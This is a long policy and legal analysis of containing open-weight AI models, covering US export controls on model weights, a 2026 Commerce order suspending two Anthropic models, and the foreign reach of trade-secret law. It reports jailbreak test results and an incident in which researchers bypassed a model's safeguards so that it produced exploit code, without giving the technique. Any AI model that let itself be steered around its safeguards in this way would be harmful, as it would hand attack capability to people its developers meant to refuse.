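Developers can still make an open model safer for people who use it as released. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models with common jailbreaks, which are wordings that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models, according to the Manhattan Institute memo. On a separate test of how easily an attacker could turn a model against its user, OpenAI's gpt-oss did at least as well as every DeepSeek model. These results matter to a business choosing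 a model, but they don't measure what a criminal could do after retraining one, so a test of whether a model is safe to publish has to include a serious attempt to remove its safeguards. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training as a possible way to make open models safer.

### A right granted on condition of secrecy

A defender of property rights could reply that the legislature can design a better right, one that gives developers stronger protection against copying and distillation on condition that they never publish the weights of a hazardous model.

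Such a condition would be a public-law rule, because the state would write it, the owner could not waive it, and an official would have to decide which models were hazardous and what counted as publishing them. A developer's private promise to an investor or insurer to keep the weights closed would be weaker, because the two parties could cancel it by agreement.

An owner who wants to publish could also decline the right. In the hypothetical starting case, publishing is worth $280 million to the owner after liability, and staying closed is worth $200 million. If the new right raises the value of staying closed to $290 million, the owner accepts it and keeps the weights private. If it raises the value only to $250 million, the owner declines it and publishes. In effect the state would be buying secrecy, and customers would pay for much of it through higher prices. The owners who gain most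 from publishing would still decline, including those who sell something else alongside the model and those who believe in openness on principle.

Trade secret law already imposes a rough version of this condition, because an owner that publishes a secret loses the right to it. Meta published Muse Glimmer's weights even though doing so gave up any trade secret in them. Threatening to cancel the new right would also be a weak penalty, because a developer that has just given its model to everyone has little use for a right to exclude people from it. The state would need a fine or an injunction that applied whether or not the developer had accepted the right, and that would be an ordinary prohibition on publishing.

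### The opposite bargain

The Manhattan Institute proposes giving frontier laboratories legal protection in exchange for publishing more. It says the laboratories want to cooperate against theft and distillation but fear antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors. Just Security reports that company lawyers won't let researchers directly contact their counterparts at other laboratories about security because the law is too unclear. Federal guidelines used to describe some legally safe ways for competitors to collaborate, but the government withdrew them in December 2024.

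The proposal, by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer in the Manhattan Institute's *New Policy Memo*, would offer laboratories a safe harbour from antitrust liability for this kind of cooperation. In return, a laboratory would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, each after an independent evaluation of its risks. The three writers want American models to compete with the Chinese ones that many developers now use, and they complain that American releases are voluntary and irregular. They accept that few models would be at once good enough to win users, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the laboratories' intellectual property.

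Unlike a right conditional on secrecy, the bargain gives the state a usable threat against a participant that breaks the terms. A laboratory that publishes one model still needs to cooperate on security for the next, so it would care about losing the safe harbour.

As a means of containment, though, the bargain has the same weakness as the conditional right, because developers can decline it. Those that joined would publish more models than they do now, each independently checked, but a developer that wanted to publish a dangerous model could stay out and skip the evaluation. The US government's voluntary testing programme would not test that model either, because the White House told companies in August 2026 that the programme would not cover open-weight models, according to The Straits Times.

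## How do export controls apply to model weights?

Unlike a bargain with the government, an export control binds a developer without its consent. Where the law requires a government licence to send a file abroad, the owner needs one even if it created the file and has a willing buyer. From January 2025 to November 2026, American regulations contained such a requirement for the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the government never enforced it. The requirement also didn't cover published weights, so an owner that needed a licence to send a model to one foreign company could have made it available to all of them by publishing the weights.

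### How the American system works

US export controls rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act lets the President regulate exports and some high-risk activities of Americans, mainly through the Commerce Department, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations. Many of the items they cover are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. Cremean's *AI Export Controls* (2026) argues that the act authorises controls on commercial AI as a dual-use technology, but that the open-source nature of AI software complicates those controls.

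An exporter has to work through several questions:

1. Do the regulations cover the item at all? They reach American goods, software and technology, and some foreign products made with them. They generally leave out anything already published.
2. Is the item on the Commerce Control List? Each entry has a code. In 4E091, the code BIS created for model weights, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. Items without an entry fall into a residual class called EAR99, and most exports of them need no licence.
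3. Does the destination, the recipient or the intended use trigger a licence requirement? Some uses, such as work on weapons of mass destruction, can trigger one even for an unlisted item.
4. Does a licence exception apply? If not, the exporter applies to BIS, which may start from a presumption of approval or of denial.

The US government can require a licence for exports, reexports and in-country transfers. If a company in California sends controlled technology to a firm in Ireland, that is an export. If the Irish firm sends it on to Kenya, that is a reexport, and if the Kenyan recipient gives it to another company in Kenya, that is an in-country transfer. BIS also treats a switch from a permitted use to a prohibited one as an in-country transfer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

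Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Technologies* defines a deemed export as sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreign person inside the United States. A company in California may therefore need a government licence before sharing a controlled file with one of its own engineers, if that engineer is a foreign person.

Violators risk prison, fines and the loss of export privileges, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. For a company with many foreign customers, losing the right to export could cost more than the fine.

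The owner of model weights cannot waive the export controls on them. A developer can give up its own claim against an employee who took its weights, but prosecutors can still charge the employee if he sent the weights abroad without a required licence. A contract that lets a buyer do anything with the weights doesn't release the buyer from the rules on reexport. Only the government can waive the controls, by granting a licence, writing an exception or declining to enforce them.

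### The 2025 control on weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS put model weights on the control list for the first time. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) set the threshold at 10^26 computational operations used in training. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on LessWrong, puts this at roughly double what the most advanced models of the time had used. The owner of a closed model above the threshold would need a government licence to send its weights to a broad set of countries, and BIS would review applications with a presumption of denial, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

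BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) bases Commerce's case for controlling model weights largely on other agencies' assessments. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence had assessed that AI models could support powerful cyberattacks, mass surveillance and advanced military uses, and could make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction. For example, a model trained on chemical or biological data might supply protocols and help with troubleshooting. The Department of Homeland Security had reached a similar view about weapons. But Commerce also expected large benefits from AI and wanted trusted companies and countries to have access to American models.

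BIS therefore let companies with headquarters in the United States or certain allied countries move controlled weights abroad without a licence, except to countries under an American arms embargo, such as China. The *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) set security conditions for many of these transfers. The company had to keep the weights on devices that no other organisation used. It also had to work out the data rate that each connection to the weights needed, and cap the connection at that rate. If someone could extract the weights through a connection within six months at that rate, the company could offer only a narrow, well-defined interface. The company also had to vet staff and guard against insiders.

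These conditions were much stricter than the "reasonable measures" that trade secret law requires, and the owner had to meet them even if it thought the weights were not worth the expense. They would have made theft from a foreign data centre harder. But they did not cover weights kept on American servers, because storing a file in the United States is not an export.

Here is how the control would have applied to a covered model belonging to an American developer:

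| What the owner wants to do | Need for a government licence |
|---|---|
| Send the weights to a company in China | Yes, and BIS would probably refuse |
| Keep the weights in its own data centre in a country not under an arms embargo | None, if it meets the exception's conditions |
| Answer foreign customers' questions from a server in the United States | None, because the weights stay where they are |
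| Publish the weights | None |

The third row did not cover distillation, since an imitator needs only the model's answers. The threshold of 10^26 operations could also miss a dangerous imitation, because training on another model's answers usually takes less computing power than developing the same abilities from scratch.

BIS also excluded closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, even if they were above the threshold. This makes sense because a foreign buyer who can download a better model gains little from a worse one. But anyone who published a strong enough model, including a Chinese company, could therefore release weaker American closed models from the control. In AISI's tests, open models trailed closed ones by roughly four to seven months on cyber tasks. If BIS had compared models by their performance on those tasks, the control might have stopped applying to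 a new closed model within about half a year, unless the gap widened.

*The Open Weight Paradox* concludes that the exemptions made the rule largely symbolic. That understates the rule's importance for the strongest closed models, whose weights nobody could download and which a foreign intelligence service would most want. The conclusion better describes the rule's effect on owners, since the leading American laboratories rarely sold those weights.

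### How the control ended

Owners had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the new requirements would have stifled American innovation. BIS told its enforcement officials to ignore the rule in the meantime, and formally rescinding it took another eighteen months.

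During that time, the control was still legally in force. Commerce told GAO that its press release only marked the start of a rulemaking. GAO agreed that the planned rescission was not yet final, but found that the decision not to enforce the control was final. In its view, the press release was a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress under the Congressional Review Act. GAO issued this finding a year after the press release, and Commerce had acted throughout that year as though the control were no longer in force.

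According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), an interim final rule effective on 19 November 2026 formally removed 4E091, along with the related control on foreign-made weights, the exception for trusted companies, and the security conditions. The same rule tightened controls on chips and on remote access to them. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives 19 January 2027 as the deadline for public comments, so BIS could still revise the rule.

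No owner ever had to comply with the licence requirement for weights, so we can't tell from this episode whether it would have slowed their spread. The episode does show a weakness of public-law controls, because a new administration used a press release to disable a requirement that an owner could not have waived.

### The powers that remain

BIS could write a new entry for weights at any time, because the rescission did not change the 2018 act. Until it does, unpublished weights that no other entry on the list covers probably fall into EAR99. Their owner can usually export them without a licence, with some exceptions.

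Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept its use-based controls, which cover support for weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence. BIS warned that training models for companies based in China or other embargoed countries could raise suspicion of such uses, and that a foreign company that did so could end up on the Entity List, which names parties that need a licence to receive American items. Because these controls depend on what the recipient is likely to do, BIS doesn't have to decide in advance which models are dangerous, but it does need evidence about the recipient, which is harder to get than a count of training operations.

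BIS can also act against one company at a time by sending an is-informed letter, which tells the company that it needs a government licence for named items. BIS doesn't have to add those items to the control list first. The June 2026 directive to Anthropic was an unpublished letter that reportedly relied on the 2018 act and the military-intelligence controls, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. BIS can send a letter within days of a model's release, much faster than it can issue a regulation. But other developers learn nothing from the letter about what they may export, and the public may never see the reasons for it. The November rule also lets BIS send such letters about exports to restricted data centres.

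Existing controls can also apply to a model's output. According to Just Security, the regulations define technology by its content, so they cover information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item whether a person or an AI produced it. If a foreign customer receives nonpublic information of this kind from a model, the developer may have exported controlled technology without exporting the weights.

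Commerce's authority over services is less clear. BIS had long advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. A developer could argue that answering questions with a hosted model is no different, provided the answers contain nothing controlled. WilmerHale doubts that the 2018 act supports every part of the November rule on remote access to chips, because BIS had asked Congress for a law granting this power and Congress had not passed one. A court might have similar doubts about access to models.

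### The published exclusion

Under the regulations, technology or software counts as published when it is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes a note in 4E091 that applied this definition to weights, and argues that Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen models all counted as published. The security conditions also stated that nothing in them prevented "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code".

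If BIS had refused an American developer a licence to sell its weights to a company in Shanghai, the developer could still have posted the same file on a public website, where that company and anyone else could have downloaded it immediately.

The exclusion treats the first upload of model weights the same as material that is already public. It is sensible for public material, since a licence requirement can't keep a file from people who have it. That reasoning doesn't apply to the first upload, when the weights are still private and a rule could make a difference.

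A control on sales alone can even push an owner towards publishing. In the earlier hypothetical, a developer with $290 million in access fees would have lost $10 million by publishing, so it kept its model closed. Suppose that $20 million of those fees came from foreign buyers of the weights, and the government refused to license the sales. The closed model would then earn $270 million, and publishing would leave the developer $10 million better off. Few developers would find the two options so close in value, but the control gives all of them more reason to publish.

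Commerce could change this by amending its own definition of "published", without a new act of Congress. It has already done so for computer files that a 3D printer can use directly to make a gun, so those files stay controlled even after someone posts them online. A similar clause could keep weights above some level of capability controlled, so that the owner would need a government licence before the first upload. Free-speech law might limit such a licence requirement. The requirement would also come too late for any model already in circulation and do little about a model that a foreign company had trained without American help.

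Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but "only at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint must stay scarce after the weights are published. Computing power is the obvious candidate, because training a frontier model, or running a large one for many users, takes a great many advanced chips. The November rule fits this approach, since BIS gave up its control on weights while tightening those on chips. Chips are a poor chokepoint for small models, however, because a criminal may be able to run one on a single consumer graphics card.

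### Europe and China

Like the American system, the European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation lists controlled items, treats electronic transmission out of the Union as an export, and excludes most technology and software in the public domain. Developers apply to national authorities for most licences. CEPA's *Curbing Code*, written before the American rule on weights, reported that the European Commission was finishing a risk assessment to decide whether to impose export controls on AI. Unless the EU narrows its public-domain exclusion, a European control on weights would leave owners free to publish them, as the American rule did.

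China may go further. In October 2026, its Ministry of Commerce published draft export controls that cover much more than the hacking tools that drew attention at the time. Shivam, in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, counts 23 AI-related technologies in the draft, including large models, AI agents for sensitive environments and chip designs. The criteria for models include training with 10^26 operations, two trillion or more parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) and a place among the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. The draft also covers models trained on important Chinese data. The ministry said the controls would not apply to access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, and that companies could still export most AI technologies.

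Under the Chinese draft's leaderboard test, a model's strength is a reason to control it, whereas under the American exclusion, a strong open model would have exempted weaker closed models from control. The leaderboard test also ranks models against each other, so a model could drop out of the top ten and stop meeting that criterion without becoming any less dangerous.

The effect on containment depends mostly on whether China's final rules treat a public upload as an export. If they do, Z.ai or Moonshot could need a government licence to publish a model that an American company could publish freely. The public had until 15 November 2026 to comment on the draft rules. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is allowing the supply of open models to continue for now while making clear that it can cut it off.

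## What happened when Washington required a licence for access to two models?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used an is-informed letter to stop Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic wanted to sell that access, so no exclusive right could have prevented the sales. The company switched both models off for everyone within hours. Eighteen days later the department withdrew the licence requirement, and no court decided whether the letter was lawful.

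### The bypass and the letter

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). They share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. A serious enough failure of Fable's safeguards would therefore have given the public something close to Mythos.

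Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Fable then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told federal officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, about the research.

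The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports David Sacks's claim that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic answered that the flaws were minor and already known. It later reported that every model it tested, including its own less capable Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in getting its product back on sale. If the results are right, though, a foreign attacker shut out of Fable could have got the same help from a Chinese model.

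The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply. It needed a government licence "until further notice" before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

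The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. The export regulations define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, and any company not incorporated in the United States. An engineer working in San Francisco on a temporary visa therefore counted as foreign.

Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so to comply it had to block everyone from the models, including American customers, whom the letter didn't cover.

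### How access came back

On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter, which removed the licence requirement only for Mythos 5 and only for named organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the department had evaluated the "diversion risks" and that Lutnick was satisfied with the safeguards. The exemption also covered foreign employees of the named organisations and of Anthropic.

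The model with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes sense because officials could check a short list of organisations that defend critical infrastructure, but couldn't check every member of the public who used Fable.

The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide on 1 July. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Lutnick confirmed the change on X. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic promised in exchange to search for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious use, and to help write standards for later models. Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless requests.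 It offered officials earlier access to future models and their safeguards so that they could test both before a broad release.

### The legal grounds

Commerce did not publish the first letter, but Bloomberg did on 16 June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, identifies two grounds in it:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
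- Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for particular transfers, where there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

Neither ground fits the letter well. The military-intelligence rule concerns a short list of countries, but the licence requirement applied to Canadians and Germans. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but calls a worldwide requirement on this ground unprecedented. The government could reply that a Chinese agency can easily pose as a customer in Canada. That is a reason to check customers everywhere, but it hardly explains why a verified Canadian company needed a licence and an unverified American one did not.

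The first ground has a procedural problem. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that section 4817 requires before it identifies an emerging technology. They also asked whether unrestricted models had the same capability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the licence requirement lifted.

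A further question is what exactly the government was controlling. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, set out three possibilities.

| What the government controls | Who is affected | Fit with the export regulations |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign employees who can open the file, but no ordinary customers | Good, because the weights are the technology itself |
| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who get such answers from the model | Arguable, because an answer may contain information needed to develop or use a controlled item |
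| All use of the model | Every foreign user and employee | Doubtful, because BIS has not traditionally treated remote use of software as an export |

The letter named the two models and made no mention of particular answers, so Commerce had to defend a control on all use.

Commerce would first have had to show that a model is "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. Mayer Brown points out that the letter never identified the items for which Fable or Mythos was necessary, and that Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

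### Is remote access an export?

Commerce's harder task was to show that Anthropic exports a model when a foreigner uses it. According to Mayer Brown, BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Companies have relied widely on these advisory opinions, which were still on the BIS website when the letter went out.

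*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, reaches a similar conclusion from the wording of the deemed-export rule, which applies to a "release" of technology or source code. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable user sends a question and receives an answer but never sees the weights, the architecture or the code.

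The Harvard Law Review essay uses an analogy to ordinary software to argue that access doesn't amount to release, even though Commerce might say it does because it makes distillation possible. Programmers write source code, and computers run a version called object code, which people can't easily read. A skilled engineer can laboriously work back from object code to source code, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. If the possibility of recovering source code doesn't make object code a controlled release, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a model's answer one.

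This is a persuasive reading of the regulations but a less persuasive account of the danger, because distillation may be far more practical than reconstructing source code, as the allegations against Moonshot suggest. Controlling access at least addresses distillation.

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill the House passed in January 2026, also counts against Commerce. It would let BIS regulate foreign remote access to controlled items, and Mayer Brown infers that legislators thought BIS lacked this power. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators also pass bills to settle a doubt, and one chamber's vote does not determine what an act from 2018 means. The advisory opinions are better evidence because they are BIS's own interpretation. BIS could change it, but a court would expect BIS to explain why.

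The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic might also have relied on the published exclusion, because so many people had access to Fable. This defence is hard to reconcile with the argument that answering a question doesn't release the model, because by the same reasoning answering millions of questions doesn't publish it.

The essay also considers whether the Treasury could have acted instead, under the statute that authorises economic sanctions. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the statute bars controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

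On balance, Commerce had good authority to keep the weights from foreigners and weak authority to stop them from using the models.

### Legion's lawsuit

Anthropic did not challenge the letter in court, but its customer Legion LegalTech did. Legion, an American company that makes software for litigators, employs developers who are Canadian nationals and work from Canada. It filed *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States* in the federal court in Washington on 23 June. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* quotes its claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential", because a company in such a fast-moving field could not regain the competitive position it lost while the model was off.

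Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). In other words, it had the owner's licence but couldn't use it without the government's. Legion argued that the order went beyond the 2018 act. It also argued, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, that no existing export classification covers access to a cloud-hosted model.

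*Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had dropped its suit after the government lifted the order. So no judge ruled on the statutory arguments, or on the free-speech and compensation questions that such an order can also raise. Commerce could still send a similar letter, and the company receiving it would know no more about its rights than Anthropic did.

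### Speed and force

Lutnick got two models withdrawn worldwide on a Friday evening with only a letter, whereas even the emergency seizure of a stolen trade secret requires a judge's order.

The letter also gave the government leverage to ask for more than compliance. Anthropic had to negotiate while its best product earned nothing, and it agreed to a list of commitments about future models. The law firm HSF Kramer thinks the threat of sudden export controls puts developers at significant risk if they stay out of the voluntary pre-release review that a 2 June executive order created. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

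HSF Kramer also concludes that negotiating may work faster than suing, as it probably did for Anthropic. But if every company that receives a letter negotiates for that reason, BIS can keep applying its theory that access is an export without a court ever examining it.

### Aim and process

Nationality is a poor way to pick out dangerous users. Under the letter, an American extortionist could have kept using the bypass, but Legion's Canadian developers could not use Fable to write legal software. The government also reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities. If Anthropic was right that those models could find the same flaws, the letter removed one of several sources of help.

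Rozenshtein warns that the ban on foreign staff might also have shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, claim that such a ban locks most engineers at American laboratories out of their own models, based on figures that put the foreign-born share of technical staff at up to 70%. Their claim overstates the effect, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom the letter did not cover.

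The second letter was much more precisely targeted because it cleared organisations by name, including their foreign employees. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. That information might let it obey another order without cutting off Americans, though foreign intelligence agents would presumably lie about their nationality.

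The government gave Anthropic little process, even for an emergency. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence, and the letter included no test the company could pass to get the models back. Legion's lawyer Diana Shutzer, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), complained of a shutdown "without warning, without evidence, and without process". She was arguing for a client, and Sacks's account suggests that Anthropic did have some warning. But written reasons and a prompt hearing would have placed little burden on the government once the models were off.

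They would also have helped answer a suspicion of bias. Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export control. Days before the letter, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a dangerous model, provided the law protected companies from favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein likewise wants Congress to write standards and a defined process.

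### Why closed weights mattered

Anthropic could obey within hours because the weights were on machines that it or its cloud partners controlled. If it had published Fable's weights on 9 June, the letter might have stopped it from serving the model, but every downloaded copy would have kept working.

An owner might have tried to escape the letter by publishing the weights and claiming the exclusion for published material. Prosecutors would probably have called the upload an unlicensed export, but foreign intelligence services would have had the weights whatever the courts decided. Anthropic had strong commercial and safety reasons not to publish them, so the government was relying on the owner's own wish to keep them private.

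Orders like this one may also push foreign customers towards models that Washington can't switch off. Z.ai released the open-weight GLM-5.2 the day after the letter and promoted it as free of borders, which Graylin and Rosenwasser treat as a response. Z.ai must have trained the model well before 12 June, so the letter could have influenced only the release date and the marketing. Chinese open-weight models had been gaining users since long before then. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, they went from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. But a business in Toronto or Berlin that lost Fable overnight now has one more reason to keep a downloaded model in reserve, because an American letter about access would not affect that copy.

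## Which reaches further abroad, a private right or an export control?

The owner of an American trade secret can sue a foreign company over sales anywhere in the world if some part of the misappropriation took place in the United States. An export control applies even if nobody stole anything, and it continues to apply each time the item is resold abroad, so it has the wider legal reach. But officials have to find the item before they can act. A Chinese court also won't enforce an American licensing requirement, whereas China has agreed by treaty to protect trade secrets.

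### Suing over a theft abroad

American courts presume that a statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress made clear that it also applies abroad. Congress did so in section 1837 of the criminal code, which extends the trade secret laws to conduct abroad if the offender is an American citizen, permanent resident or company, or if "an act in furtherance of the offense" took place in the United States.

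Motorola relied on the second condition against Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios. Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Motorola Solutions, Inc. v. Hytera Communications Corporation Ltd* (2024) recounts that Hytera hired three Motorola engineers, who downloaded thousands of files before they left. Hytera then sold radios that worked just like Motorola's. The engineers were based in Malaysia, but Hytera had promoted the radios at American trade shows, and the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit treated that as an act in furtherance. It was the first appeals court to apply the 2016 act abroad. According to Maynard Nexsen's *Court Rules Federal Trade Secrets Law Applies to Conduct and Sales* (2024), an owner who meets the test can recover damages on the defendant's worldwide sales. Bloomberg Law's *Motorola's $407 Million Win Proves Long Arm of Trade Secrets Law* (2024)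 reports that Motorola kept an award of $407 million.

Motorola did worse with its copyright claim. The court refused damages for foreign activity because Motorola had not proved an initial infringement inside the United States, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Seventh Circuit Explores Copyright and Trade Secret Extraterritoriality*.

The developer would probably meet the trade secret test if a thief copied weights from an American server, but might not if the thief took them from a data centre in Ireland and never offered the resulting model to Americans.

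Hytera asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling, arguing that section 1837 covers only an "offense", meaning a crime, and that Congress left the section unchanged when it created the civil claim (Hytera, 2025). Transnational Litigation Blog's *More Thoughts on the Seventh Circuit's Motorola Decision* (2024) also expressed surprise at how easily the court carried a criminal provision over to civil suits. The Seventh Circuit had reasoned that the section applies to the whole chapter, and that Congress put the civil claim in that chapter. That reading is reasonable, but the decision binds federal trial courts in only three states.

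### Stopping imports

An owner can also ask the International Trade Commission, a federal agency, to block imports. Section 337 of the Tariff Act of 1930 lets the commission exclude goods on grounds of unfair competition, including goods made with a stolen trade secret.

The leading case is *TianRui v. International Trade Commission* (2011). The American company Amsted had licensed a secret process for casting steel railway wheels to foundries in China. TianRui, a Chinese rival, hired nine employees away from one of those foundries and used the process itself. Although all of the misappropriation happened in China, the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that reviews the commission's decisions, let the commission bar the wheels because the imports harmed an industry in the United States.

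This remedy works without a foreign company's cooperation, since customs officers can stop the wheels at the port. It is much less effective for model weights. In *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015), which concerned digital models of teeth sent from Pakistan, the same court held that the commission has power over material things but not over data sent across the internet. The commission could therefore exclude a robot with stolen weights stored inside it, but not a download of the same weights. It also cannot stop anyone from using the weights in China.

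### Getting an order obeyed in China

The Constitution requires a foreign company to have some real connection with the United States before an American court can hear an ordinary lawsuit against it. Hytera had such a connection because it sold radios to Americans. A Chinese laboratory that has no American office and posts its models online could argue that it has none. Opening accounts with an American developer would weaken that argument, especially if the terms of use named a Californian court, but the developer would first have to prove that the laboratory was behind accounts in other people's names.

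Most of the evidence would be in China too. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies from giving a foreign court data stored in China without official approval. An American judge can order the company to produce the data anyway, and can penalise a refusal by letting the jury assume that the data would have hurt the company's case. The owner might then win without learning how many copies of the weights exist or who has them.

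The owner would then have to enforce the judgment. The United States and China have no treaty on enforcing each other's judgments. Chinese courts have recognised some American commercial judgments, but an owner could not rely on them to enforce a large award of punitive damages, let alone an order to delete a model. In practice, the owner would have to enforce the judgment against the laboratory's property and sales outside China, and a laboratory that gives its models away may have little of either.

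The owner could instead sue in China. Article 39 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, obliges members to protect valuable secrets against acquisition or use "contrary to honest commercial practices". China is a member, and its unfair competition law protects trade secrets. A Chinese court could order a laboratory to stop using stolen weights and enforce the order, which no American court or agency can do there.

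The TRIPS agreement doesn't settle whether distillation is dishonest, and it gives an owner little help getting the other side's documents. Only a government can bring a complaint under the agreement itself. Since 2019, a government that loses such a case has been able to stall it indefinitely by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has too few members to hear appeals.

### Controls that follow the item

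The reexport rules bind a dealer in Dubai who wants to resell controlled American servers to a buyer in Shenzhen, even if he has never dealt with the manufacturer.

American controls also cover some things that have never been in the United States. Under a foreign direct product rule, an item made abroad is subject to American regulations if its maker used specified American technology, software or equipment. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains that a worldwide rule of this kind covers Nvidia's AI processors, most of which are made by the Taiwanese company TSMC. A chip stays covered after it is built into a foreign server, according to The National Law Review. TSMC has a strong reason to comply because it would struggle to make advanced chips without American equipment.

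The short-lived control on weights had its own foreign direct product rule, which Holland & Knight lists among the provisions BIS removed in November 2026. That rule could have given Washington authority over some closed models that foreign companies trained abroad on controlled chips, including models made without American weights or data, which exclusive rights don't reach.

BIS can also act against a particular recipient by putting it on the Entity List, and it typically presumes that it will refuse licences to supply that company. Some listings carry a note, Footnote 4, that extends them to more foreign-made goods. When BIS applied this note to two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries, foundries needed a government licence to send them chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

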